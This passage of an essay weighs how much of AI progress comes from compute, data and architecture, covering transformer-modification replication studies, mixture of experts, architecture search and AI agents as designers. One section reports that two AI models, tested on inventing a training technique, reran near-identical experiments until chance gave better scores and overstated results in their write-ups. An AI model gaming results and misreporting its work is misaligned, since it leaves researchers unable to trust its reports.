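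Kaplan's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is stronger evidence against raw scale, because some of those models advanced the frontier. Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP the year before. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the figure includes post-training, so a huge reinforcement-learning run cannot account for the difference. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that because the figure covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest could still exceed 10^26 FLOP.

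In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The company expected future models to be much bigger. Some may be, but several frontier models since then have stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

### Current estimates of yearly progress

Estimates of how fast software improves differ by more than a factor of ten. The table lists several, most of them from the Epoch AI essay, including a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The last column shows compute's share of progress on a logarithmic scale if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

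| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | 76% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), updated data | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 56% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 | 56% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2 to 50 | 44% |
| Anson Ho's guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 38% |
| MIRI's overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 | 32% |

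The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 95 percent intervals and others are 80 percent or narrower. Patel and Han's range is the narrowest partly because it reflects only the noise in their experiment. They expected their figure to be low because they tested only small models, with one recipe and one data set per year.

The sixfold estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* depends heavily on the method. A different regression gives 20-fold a year, and directly comparing models with similar scores gives about tenfold, with individual results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. All three estimates are based on benchmark scores, so they combine gains from better data with gains from better algorithms.

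AI laboratories may count some gains twice when they estimate algorithmic progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about a fourfold improvement a year. Byrnes doubts this estimate and gives an example of how such a figure could arise. A company buys more chips, and the added communication between them lowers utilization from 60 to 40 percent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 percent. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the full capacity of the new chips as growth in compute, it counts the same improvement twice.

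Growing budgets can also inflate the figures. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous year's methods. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods show a gain of about 3.3-fold. But with only 10^25 FLOP, the new methods might do as well as the old ones with 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference comes from the larger budget, and it is small when companies measure every year but much larger when they compare methods a decade apart.

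Post-training is the least certain part of these estimates because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. Ho cites a roughly tenfold saving from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. Anthropic informally estimated a threefold gain a year from post-training but gave no reasoning.

### How the choice of test affects data's share

A study based on loss can miss much of what better data contributes. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues judged models by how well they predicted Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. Training on mathematics problems may make a model much better at mathematics without helping it predict Wikipedia. Cleaner text could lower the loss somewhat, but the loss would hardly reflect the careful targeting that Millidge describes.

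Benchmarks have the opposite weakness, since developers can choose training data that resembles the test. Millidge compares recent models to a child drilled for an exam, and expects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure internet forums from 2008. Millidge considers such knowledge unimportant. Even so, a benchmark gain from better data partly reflects how closely the data matches the benchmark, and it could shrink on other tasks.

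In Patel and Han's results, for example, the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code and patents. OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which may test little of what a model learns from code or patents. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test.

Ho thinks tuning to benchmarks should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models generalize to other tasks to some extent. That seems reasonable for the overall rate of progress. But tuning has more effect on estimates of how much data contributed relative to architecture, because a developer can tailor data to a particular test far more easily than they can tailor an architecture.

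### Data that comes from other models

Synthetic data complicates the division further, because a model has to generate it. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, and took 3 percent as much compute to train. That is about a 33-fold reduction, but it excludes the compute used to train BERT.

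If BERT's training is included, the first student takes 103 percent of BERT's compute, so it saves nothing. But BERT can be reused as the teacher, and ten students of the same size would average 13 percent each, a nearly eightfold saving. How much of that saving is due to data is debatable, since the teacher's knowledge came from its own compute, architecture and training text.

Distillation is also better at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at producing new ones. Ho notes that a lab that has never trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to match its best model with less compute, but not to surpass it.

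Reinforcement learning depends on earlier progress in a similar way. It can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes finds one. Millidge thinks the method began to work partly because better data had made base models good enough to succeed occasionally. Ho suspects the same training would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

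## What changes to the transformer have gained since 2017

Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain from newer model recipes includes the effect of better training settings, so it can't be used to isolate the contribution of changes to the transformer's structure. Researchers have proposed many such changes. If most of them work, architecture has kept driving progress since 2017, but if few do, its contribution was mostly one large gain from replacing the LSTM.

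### More than 40 modifications in one codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021) reimplemented more than 40 proposed changes and compared them with a 223-million-parameter baseline, a lightly updated version of the original transformer. They kept the training settings fixed and, in most cases, held either the number of parameters or the amount of arithmetic roughly constant. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then on language understanding, summarization and question answering tasks. They also trained each one from scratch to translate English into German.

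Most of the changes didn't help. These are some of the results:

| Change | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU activation function | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 |
| RMSNorm normalization | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 |
| Mixture of softmaxes (averages several output distributions) | 232 | 2.24 | 1.821 |
| Switch Transformer (a mixture-of-experts design) | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 |
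| Dynamic convolution instead of self-attention | 257 | 2.65 | 2.047 |
| Universal Transformer (applies one layer repeatedly) | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 |

Most of the successful changes were simple, such as a new activation function, or else added parameters or slowed training. Several others, including mixture of experts, came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the test, which suggests that a gain can depend on details of the surrounding code.

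Narang and colleagues also checked whether faulty reimplementation explained the failures. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. To see whether the fixed settings were to blame, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt, and the better one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the baseline's 2.182 after the same number of steps. The team concluded that changes to the transformer often don't carry over to other implementations and tasks.

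### Nineteen newer modifications

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at the Chinese technology company Tencent with newer proposals and larger models, in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They count 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline.

The baseline has 1.2 billion parameters and already includes SwiGLU, RMSNorm and rotary position encoding. Every variant trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and the arithmetic per step differed by at most 0.13 percent. Zhao and colleagues judged the models by their average accuracy on 12 tests, including science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning.

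Two training runs of the same design give slightly different results, partly because the starting weights are random. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the baseline three times with different random seeds. The scores were 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent, with a mean of 48.29 and a standard deviation of 0.208 points. They used this standard deviation as a noise floor and expressed each result as a z-score:

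z = (score − 48.29) / 0.208

If the noise follows a bell curve, a change with no effect will fall more than about two standard deviations from the mean in one test out of 20. With that threshold, six modifications helped, six hurt and seven made no detectable difference.

With 19 tests, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62 percent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. A result then counts only if the probability of getting it by chance is below 0.0026, which requires a z-score of about 3. Two improvements met this threshold, as did five of the six harmful changes.

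Zhao and colleagues then tried 12 of the modifications with 3 billion parameters. The table shows a selection:

| Change | Score at 1.2 billion | z-score | Score at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick (removes small attention weights) | 49.22 | +4.47 | 50.84 |
| HybridNorm (normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward network) | 48.96 | +3.19 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm (normalizes queries and keys) | 48.82 | +2.51 | 51.29 |
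| Selective attention (suppresses distracting tokens) | 48.74 | +2.15 | 50.97 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU (a relative of SwiGLU) | 48.63 | +1.60 | 51.58 |
| QK-Norm with selective attention | 48.52 | +1.11 | 51.08 |
| None (baseline) | 48.29 | 0 | 49.89 |
| HyperConnections (adds a second residual path) | 46.26 | −9.79 | Training failed |
| Sigmoid attention (scores each token separately) | 32.17 | −77.68 | 31.87 |

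HybridNorm, one of the two modifications that passed the correction, failed at the larger size with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Normalizing after the feed-forward network is known to let the signal's variance grow with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Softpick is therefore the only modification that passed both tests.

Even Softpick's success is less certain than its z-score suggests, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Zhao and colleagues also ran Softpick three times and compared the two sets of runs with a t-test, which allows for that uncertainty and gave a p-value of 0.0053. They chose Softpick for repeat runs because it was among the strongest modifications, so the p-value needs correcting for the number they tested, although they treat it as independent of that number. Multiplying by 19 gives 0.10,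 above the usual threshold of 0.05. HybridNorm had only one successful run, and a comparable test gives about 0.11 before any correction.

At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their average advantage was 1.2 points, compared with 0.5 at the smaller size. But the baseline ran only once at 3 billion parameters, and an unlucky baseline run would inflate all seven differences. The ranking also changed so much that results at the smaller size were little help in predicting the best modification at the larger one.

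### What Softpick changes

Because softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, an attention head (one of a layer's parallel attention operations) must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. Heads often put the surplus on the first token, a habit known as an attention sink. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed a function that lets a head give no weight to anything:

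Softpick(x)_i = max(e^(x_i) − 1, 0) / Σ_j |e^(x_j) − 1|

Here x_i is the score of token i, and tokens with a score of zero or less get no weight. Zhao and colleagues tested a different formula under the same name. They computed the ordinary softmax weights, subtracted 1/n (where n is the number of tokens) and set negative results to zero. For four tokens with invented scores, the weights are:

| Score | Softmax | Softpick as proposed | Version tested by Zhao and colleagues |
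|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The modification that did best under the correction is thus related to Softpick but is not Softpick itself. Softpick matched softmax in a model with 340 million parameters. In a model with 1.8 billion, Zuhri and colleagues found that Softpick's training loss was 0.12 higher than softmax's and its accuracy on four tests was 2.5 to 6 points lower, at least with settings chosen for softmax.

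### How small the gains are in compute

The improvements that Zhao and colleagues found are small when converted into compute. QK-Norm lowered the loss from 2.489 to 2.477, and their version of Softpick lowered it to 2.481. If loss falls with compute C as C^−0.05, as in the 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues, these improvements are equivalent to training the baseline with about 1.10 and 1.06 times as much compute. Two runs of the unmodified baseline on different hardware differed by 0.015 in loss, more than either improvement.

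A compute-equivalent gain based on loss can also badly understate the harm a change does. Replacing softmax with sigmoid attention raised loss by only 2.3 percent, which by the same conversion would take about 1.6 times as much compute to make up. Yet average accuracy fell by 16 points, and accuracy on a test that asks for the last word of a passage fell from 42 percent to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues suspect that without softmax, the model could not concentrate its attention on the word it needed.

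### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts is the largest change that developers have widely adopted, and it gave the lowest loss in the 2021 test. Zhao and colleagues did not include it. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the few highest-scoring ones process it, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

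Estimates of the gain from mixture of experts range from about 2-fold to 11-fold. Gundlach and colleagues chose a figure of at most 2-fold after reviewing earlier comparisons, including a 2021 study of image models that found a slightly smaller gain. Sanderson and colleagues chose 7-fold to 11-fold. Their lower figure comes from the Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times faster than a dense model that used the same arithmetic per token. Their upper figure comes from comparing the 2.8 million GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 with the 30.8 million used for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. Those two models also differ in training data, chips and other design choices, so the 11-fold figure is a poor measure of what mixture of experts contributed.

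Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in how sparse the models are and how much compute they use. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and fitted a formula for the gain over a dense model. The gain depends on the compute budget, the share of experts active for each token and the size of the experts. The formula gives these values for two designs:

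| Training compute (FLOP) | 25% of experts active, large experts | 3.1% of experts active, small experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10^20 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 10^22 | 2.1 | 7.2 |

One researcher could correctly report about a twofold gain from testing the first design, while another could correctly report a sevenfold gain from testing the second at a large enough budget.

The last row lies beyond the budgets used to fit the formula, but Tian and colleagues tested the sevenfold prediction directly. They trained two models on a trillion tokens each: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the dense model's compute, and it had a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a range of tests.

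It is less clear whether mixture of experts changes how fast loss falls with compute. In the fitted formula, the sparser design's gain grows about 1.6-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants, not its exponents, so the gain would stay about the same at every compute budget.

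The sevenfold saving is only in arithmetic. The mixture-of-experts model in that comparison has almost three times as many parameters as the dense one, and the chips must store all of them. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) points out that in comparisons at equal compute, the sparse model can have nearly 100 times as many parameters as the dense one. In that study's experiments with total parameters and compute both equal, a mixture-of-experts model could still outperform a dense one, but only if it was carefully designed.

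Communication between chips adds overhead. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that increasing sparsity up to 98 percent lowered the achievable loss at all five compute budgets tested. But, as the title indicates, the most compute-efficient design does not make the best use of a cluster of chips.

### Do small gains mean that architecture no longer matters?

The tests by Narang and Zhao and their colleagues measure how well a new design works with training settings chosen for the old one. Narang and colleagues defended this by arguing that a useful change should not need much retuning. That standard is reasonable for a developer who wants a drop-in improvement, but it is too strict for judging what architecture can contribute. The transformer itself might have looked worse under it, since Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs used the optimizers SGD or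 RMSProp, while their transformer did better with AdamW.

Some of the newer modifications were at a further disadvantage in these tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version of HyperConnections because their code could not support the full design. They also trained on passages of only 1,024 tokens, although one of the failed changes was designed for much longer texts. Their largest runs used about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute for Grok 4, so they could have missed gains that appear only at larger scale.

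Other changes have benefits that do not show up in a comparison of training efficiency. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, so the model has much less to store while it generates text. Sanderson and colleagues report that in the original 2019 experiments this left training speed almost unchanged and made predictions very slightly worse. But it made the decoder about 12 times faster, cutting the time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. In their own small models, it reduced training efficiency. A laboratory that looked only at training loss would have rejected it.

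Gundlach and colleagues found that RMSNorm saves only a little compute but makes training more stable. A run that fails halfway wastes the compute it used, and a comparison of completed runs doesn't count that loss.

Small gains can also compound. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold, though not all of these are architectural. Ten independent 1.2-fold gains would multiply to about 6.2-fold.

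It is uncertain how much of that would remain in practice. In their smaller model, Sanderson and colleagues measured a combined gain of 3.5-fold, close to the 3.65-fold product of the separate gains. But in the fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues, the gain was only 1.33-fold, compared with an expected 3.55-fold. If ten 1.2-fold gains shrank by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, their combined gain would be only about 1.5-fold. Gains also overlapped in the Tencent results, where, at 1.2 billion parameters, QK-Norm and selective attention scored lower together than either did alone.

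The success rate in 2026 was low partly because the baseline was stronger. SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which passed the 2021 test, were part of the standard design that the newer modifications had to beat. Architecture can keep improving even if most proposals fail, as long as developers keep the few that work.

Nothing since 2017 has matched the estimated gain from the transformer. The component changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured together bring less than a tenfold gain. Their extrapolation to 2023 assumes a twofold gain from mixture of experts. On a logarithmic scale, that is 9 percent of algorithmic progress, compared with 72 percent for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. If the gain from mixture of experts were sevenfold, the shares would be 21 and 63 percent. The sevenfold figure comes from a 2025 design, so it fits recent models better than those of 2023.

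## What automated architecture search has found

Most hand-made changes to the transformer have brought small gains, but people can design and test only a few at a time. Automated searches can test thousands, so if much better architectures were common, these searches should have found some by now.

### How a search works

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides a search into a space of possible designs, a method for choosing which designs to try, and a method for scoring them. The program picks a design, trains it, scores it, and uses the scores so far to choose the next one. At the end, researchers retrain the best few designs at full size.

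The space of all possible networks is far too large to search, so researchers usually search for a small building block, called a cell, and repeat it. In one search space for recurrent cells, a cell has eight steps, each using one of four functions. That gives 65,536 combinations of functions, before counting the ways to connect the steps.

Early searches fully trained every candidate, which took thousands of GPU-days. Later searches mostly use a proxy that needs less compute, such as a smaller network or a shorter training run, on the assumption that designs that do well on the proxy will also do well at full size.

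### Searching for a better LSTM

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a recurrent network, called the controller, to design neural networks one choice at a time. For an image network, the choices included the size and number of the filters in each layer. They then trained the resulting network and used its accuracy on held-out images as the controller's reward. When the reward was above the average of earlier rewards, an update made the controller more likely to repeat those choices.

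The search for an image-classification network trained 12,800 networks, up to 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The best one had an error rate of 3.65 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. That was 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best for a network of a similar design.

For language, Zoph and Le searched for a cell to replace the LSTM. Their best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model. But the LSTM had been undertuned. In 2017 other researchers reached 59.5 with an ordinary LSTM by searching for better training settings, according to a comparison in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018). Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015) and Greff and colleagues had already run large searches over recurrent cells and found little that improved on the LSTM.

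### Random search does about as well

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* introduced ENAS, a method that cut the compute needed for a search by a factor of more than 1,000. All candidate architectures share one set of weights, so ENAS doesn't have to train each one from scratch. It found a recurrent cell in about 10 hours on a single graphics processor.

Li and Talwalkar asked whether such methods were any better than picking designs at random. Earlier papers had compared their methods with only one to 24 random designs. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS, a leading method that adjusts the design by gradient descent. They tested two kinds of random search, one that stops unpromising runs early and one that uses shared weights. The results on the Penn Treebank were:

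| Recurrent design | How researchers found it | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with a mixture of softmaxes | By hand | 54.4 |
| Cell | Random search with shared weights | 55.5 (56.5 in a second run) |
| Cell | DARTS | 55.7 (55.9 in a second run) |
| LSTM | By hand, with automated tuning of its settings | 56.3 |
| Cell | ENAS | 56.3 as published, 58.6 when retrained |
| Cell | Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |

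The hand-made design in the first row beat every searched cell. However, its mixture of softmaxes changes only the output layer, and Li and Talwalkar expected it to improve their own cell too. On CIFAR-10, random search with shared weights averaged 2.85 percent error, close to the 2.76 percent published for DARTS. In 2020, Yang and colleagues also found that random designs matched those found by many search methods in the same space.

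One explanation is that the designs in these spaces are nearly equally good, so it hardly matters which one a method picks. Another is that the proxy scores are too noisy to guide the search. Li and Talwalkar found evidence of noise when they retrained four finalists. After 300 passes through the data, the finalists' perplexities were within 0.2 points of each other, and one that was tied for second finished last after 3,600 passes.

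### Evolving the transformer

Later searches at Google started from the transformer and used evolution, in which a program makes random changes to good designs and keeps the ones that score well. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) scored candidate designs on English-to-German translation. Translation models take a lot of compute to train, so the search began with copies of the transformer instead of random designs. Google Research's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* explains that this kept the search in a part of the design space already known to be strong.

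The first version of "The Evolved Transformer" reported that a large Evolved Transformer needed half as many FLOP as a transformer for the same quality. The final version reported that the Evolved Transformer matched the original large transformer with 37.6 percent fewer parameters. At about 7 million parameters, it beat a transformer of the same size by 0.7 points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality.

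*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched a much more open space. Its candidates were short programs made of basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication, and self-attention had to be built from these. Most such programs are useless. Among random programs as long as the transformer's, 78 percent broke down numerically within five minutes of training. This search also began with copies of the transformer.

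The search tried about 25,000 programs with about 35 million parameters each, on passages of 64 tokens. It dropped the weaker half of the candidates at each of several checkpoints. This and shorter training runs reduced the compute needed for the search about 21-fold.

Two simple changes account for most of Primer's gain. One squares the output of the activation function in the feed-forward network. The other adds a small convolution after the attention layer computes its queries, keys and values. This convolution mixes each position's numbers with those of the two positions before it.

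The reported savings depend heavily on the baseline. In a model with 537 million parameters, Primer needed 4.2 times less compute than T5, an earlier Google transformer, to reach the same perplexity. But So and colleagues also trained a strengthened T5 with SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two improvements that people had already found by hand. The training times, in chip-hours, were:

| Target perplexity | Original T5 | Strengthened T5 | Primer |
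|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | Not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

At the easier target, the hand-made improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.4, and Primer cut it by only a further factor of 1.2. At the harder target, Primer needed half as much compute as the model with the hand-made improvements.

When David So and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, Primer reduced the compute needed to match the transformer by a roughly constant factor. The factor grew with compute when they kept the model size fixed and trained for longer, because a model of fixed size gradually stops improving. They acknowledge that researchers could inflate such comparisons by training the baseline longer than necessary.

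The 2021 tests by Narang and colleagues are a reason for caution about any gain reported from a single codebase. Primer did better than most proposals by beating the ordinary transformer in three codebases without retuning. With 1.9 billion parameters, it matched a transformer that used three times as much compute, although that transformer lacked the hand-made improvements. In models with a separate encoder and decoder, Primer did no better than the strengthened baseline.

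### AI agents as designers

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to propose architectures, write the code and interpret the results. Xu, Liu and colleagues built ASI-Arch, a system for improving linear attention (*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, 2025). This family of designs replaces the transformer's growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size, so the compute needed to process a text grows in proportion to its length.

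ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments with 20-million-parameter networks. Of the designs tested, 1,350 beat a baseline called DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them with 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters. The best scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet on average across 14 accuracy tests, compared with 0.34 points for Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers.

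These gains are less impressive than the number of discoveries suggests. The system judged all 105 designs against the same baseline, so they were not 105 successive improvements. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on tests used during the search but only 0.29 points on new ones. The comparison also held training tokens equal rather than training time, and the finalists trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet.

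Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where each design idea came from. In the 105 best designs, 48.6 percent of ideas came from a library of about 100 human papers, 44.8 percent from the system's earlier experiments, and 6.6 percent were original. The best designs mostly combined gates and convolutions, which were already familiar.

Xu and colleagues also tested OpenEvolve, an open-source program in the style of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code with language models. Both ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve used the same language model and made 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a usable design in 37.4 percent of its attempts, compared with 8.3 percent for OpenEvolve. ASI-Arch's best design lowered DeltaNet's loss by 6.4 percent, and OpenEvolve's best lowered it by 0.9 percent.

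*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes a search by 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a profile from a different discipline, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. They had 80 attempts to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent linear attention design, using models with 150 million parameters.

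Their best design adds a second memory that contributes the same information to every query. At 1.3 billion parameters and equal training compute, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category, including language modeling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 16.05 to 15.74. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, that improvement is equivalent to training with about 1.15 times as much compute. The same rough conversion gives 1.2 times at 150 million parameters, so the gain shows no sign of growing with scale.

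The search also showed how easily agents get stuck. Without the disciplinary profiles, the team found its best design on attempt 22. With them, it found a better one on attempt 68, although Liu and colleagues ran each version only once. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) similarly found that when language models proposed designs, results improved quickly and then stalled. A conventional search starting from the stalled design improved it further. In both cases better designs were available, so the plateau came from how the search chose designs.

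### A known improvement that agents missed

A search that finds no improvement is strong evidence that none exists only if it would probably have found one. Epoch AI tested this for training methods in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a published post-training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper describing it, to invent a technique that beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

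GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the published technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after adjusting for slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, scored higher by partly reconstructing the published technique, but still fell short of its full gain.

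Agents have also struggled with open-ended research questions. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

Neither test involved searching for an architecture, which is easier in one respect because a program can score every candidate automatically. But the agents failed to find a better method that Owen and Bye knew existed, so their failure to find a much better architecture would be weak evidence that none exists.

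### A flat landscape or a narrow search

The results so far are consistent with performance varying fairly little among designs similar to the transformer. A search of about 25,000 programs found at most a twofold gain over a transformer with the best hand-made improvements. Random search did about as well as guided search, though those comparisons used recurrent and convolutional cells rather than transformers. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) reports that several common additions, such as gated attention, gave little or no improvement over a strong small transformer.

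However, most searches could not move far from designs researchers already knew. Zoph and Le's controller could only build cells that computed each hidden state from the current word and the previous state. This ruled out self-attention, so a longer search would not have found the transformer. Google's later searches started from the transformer. Liu and colleagues let their agents change the memory but not the depth, width or feed-forward network. Both teams that used agents were improving linear attention, and neither compared its designs with a standard transformer.

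Testing designs on small models can also mislead a search. Primer's search favored a very wide feed-forward network, which helped a lot at 35 million parameters but less in larger models. Researchers noticed this error because they retrained the winner at larger sizes, but that check would miss the opposite error, in which the search discards a design that performs poorly when small but improves faster with scale.

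Even so, small scale alone probably does not explain why no search has found a successor to the transformer, and the limited search spaces are the more important weakness. ASI-Arch's proxy runs each took about 10^17 FLOP. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which stopped at about that budget, the LSTM already needed 8 to 29 times as much compute as the transformer. A search with proxies of that size should have detected an advance as large as the transformer if its space included one.

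Some searches also rule out slow designs before measuring how well they learn. Liu and colleagues rejected any candidate whose training steps took at least 1.2 times as long as the baseline's, and ASI-Arch stopped runs that were more than twice as slow. Primer's search had no such rule and gave every candidate the same training budget. The two most useful changes it found slowed each step but reduced the number of steps needed. The Latent Recurrent Transformer uses about twice as much compute per update as a standard transformer, so the 1.2-fold limit would probably have excluded it. Yet *Latent Recurrent Transformer* reports better results at equal total compute for all three budgets tested, and the advantage grew with the budget.

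## Image recognition, where two architectures were scaled side by side

After the transformer reached image recognition in 2020, developers kept improving the older architecture, the convolutional network, and trained both with large budgets. Image recognition therefore allows a large-scale comparison that architecture searches and small LSTM experiments cannot provide for language.

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. At each location, a filter multiplies the values in a square, perhaps 3 by 3, by its weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner can detect the same kind of edge in another. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so their values depend on larger parts of the image. AlexNet and residual networks (ResNets) are convolutional.

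A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, adds a position encoding and feeds the results to an almost standard transformer, in which every patch can attend to every other from the first layer on. Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears, whereas a vision transformer has to learn most of this from examples.

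### Progress since AlexNet

Most comparisons use ImageNet, a dataset with 1.3 million training photographs that researchers also used to test the first residual networks. Unless noted otherwise, accuracy below is the percentage of held-out photographs for which a network's first guess is correct.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, which had the right answer among its first five guesses for 79.1 percent of photographs. By 2019 the compute had fallen 44-fold. Some networks needed fewer passes through the training data, and others needed less arithmetic per pass:

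| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in arithmetic per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Hernandez and Brown credited the 44-fold gain to sparser connections, normalization, residual connections, architecture search and a better choice of network size. All of these except size are architectural, so this is one of the few large measured gains that mostly reflect architecture.

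The training recipe still contributed to the measured gain. AlexNet kept its original learning-rate schedule, in which the rate drops in steps, while the other networks that Hernandez and Brown trained had a smoother one, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet also improved very little in the last third of its training. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, the gain would have been 30-fold.

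A new architecture can also advance the field without saving compute. VGG-11, from 2014, needed more compute than AlexNet at every level of accuracy AlexNet could reach, but its final accuracy was higher.

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results for more than 100 image classifiers instead of training networks themselves. They modeled accuracy P as the product of two S-shaped functions, one for effective compute and one for effective data:

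P = σ(C) · σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year · (Year − 2012) + α_compute · ln(compute)

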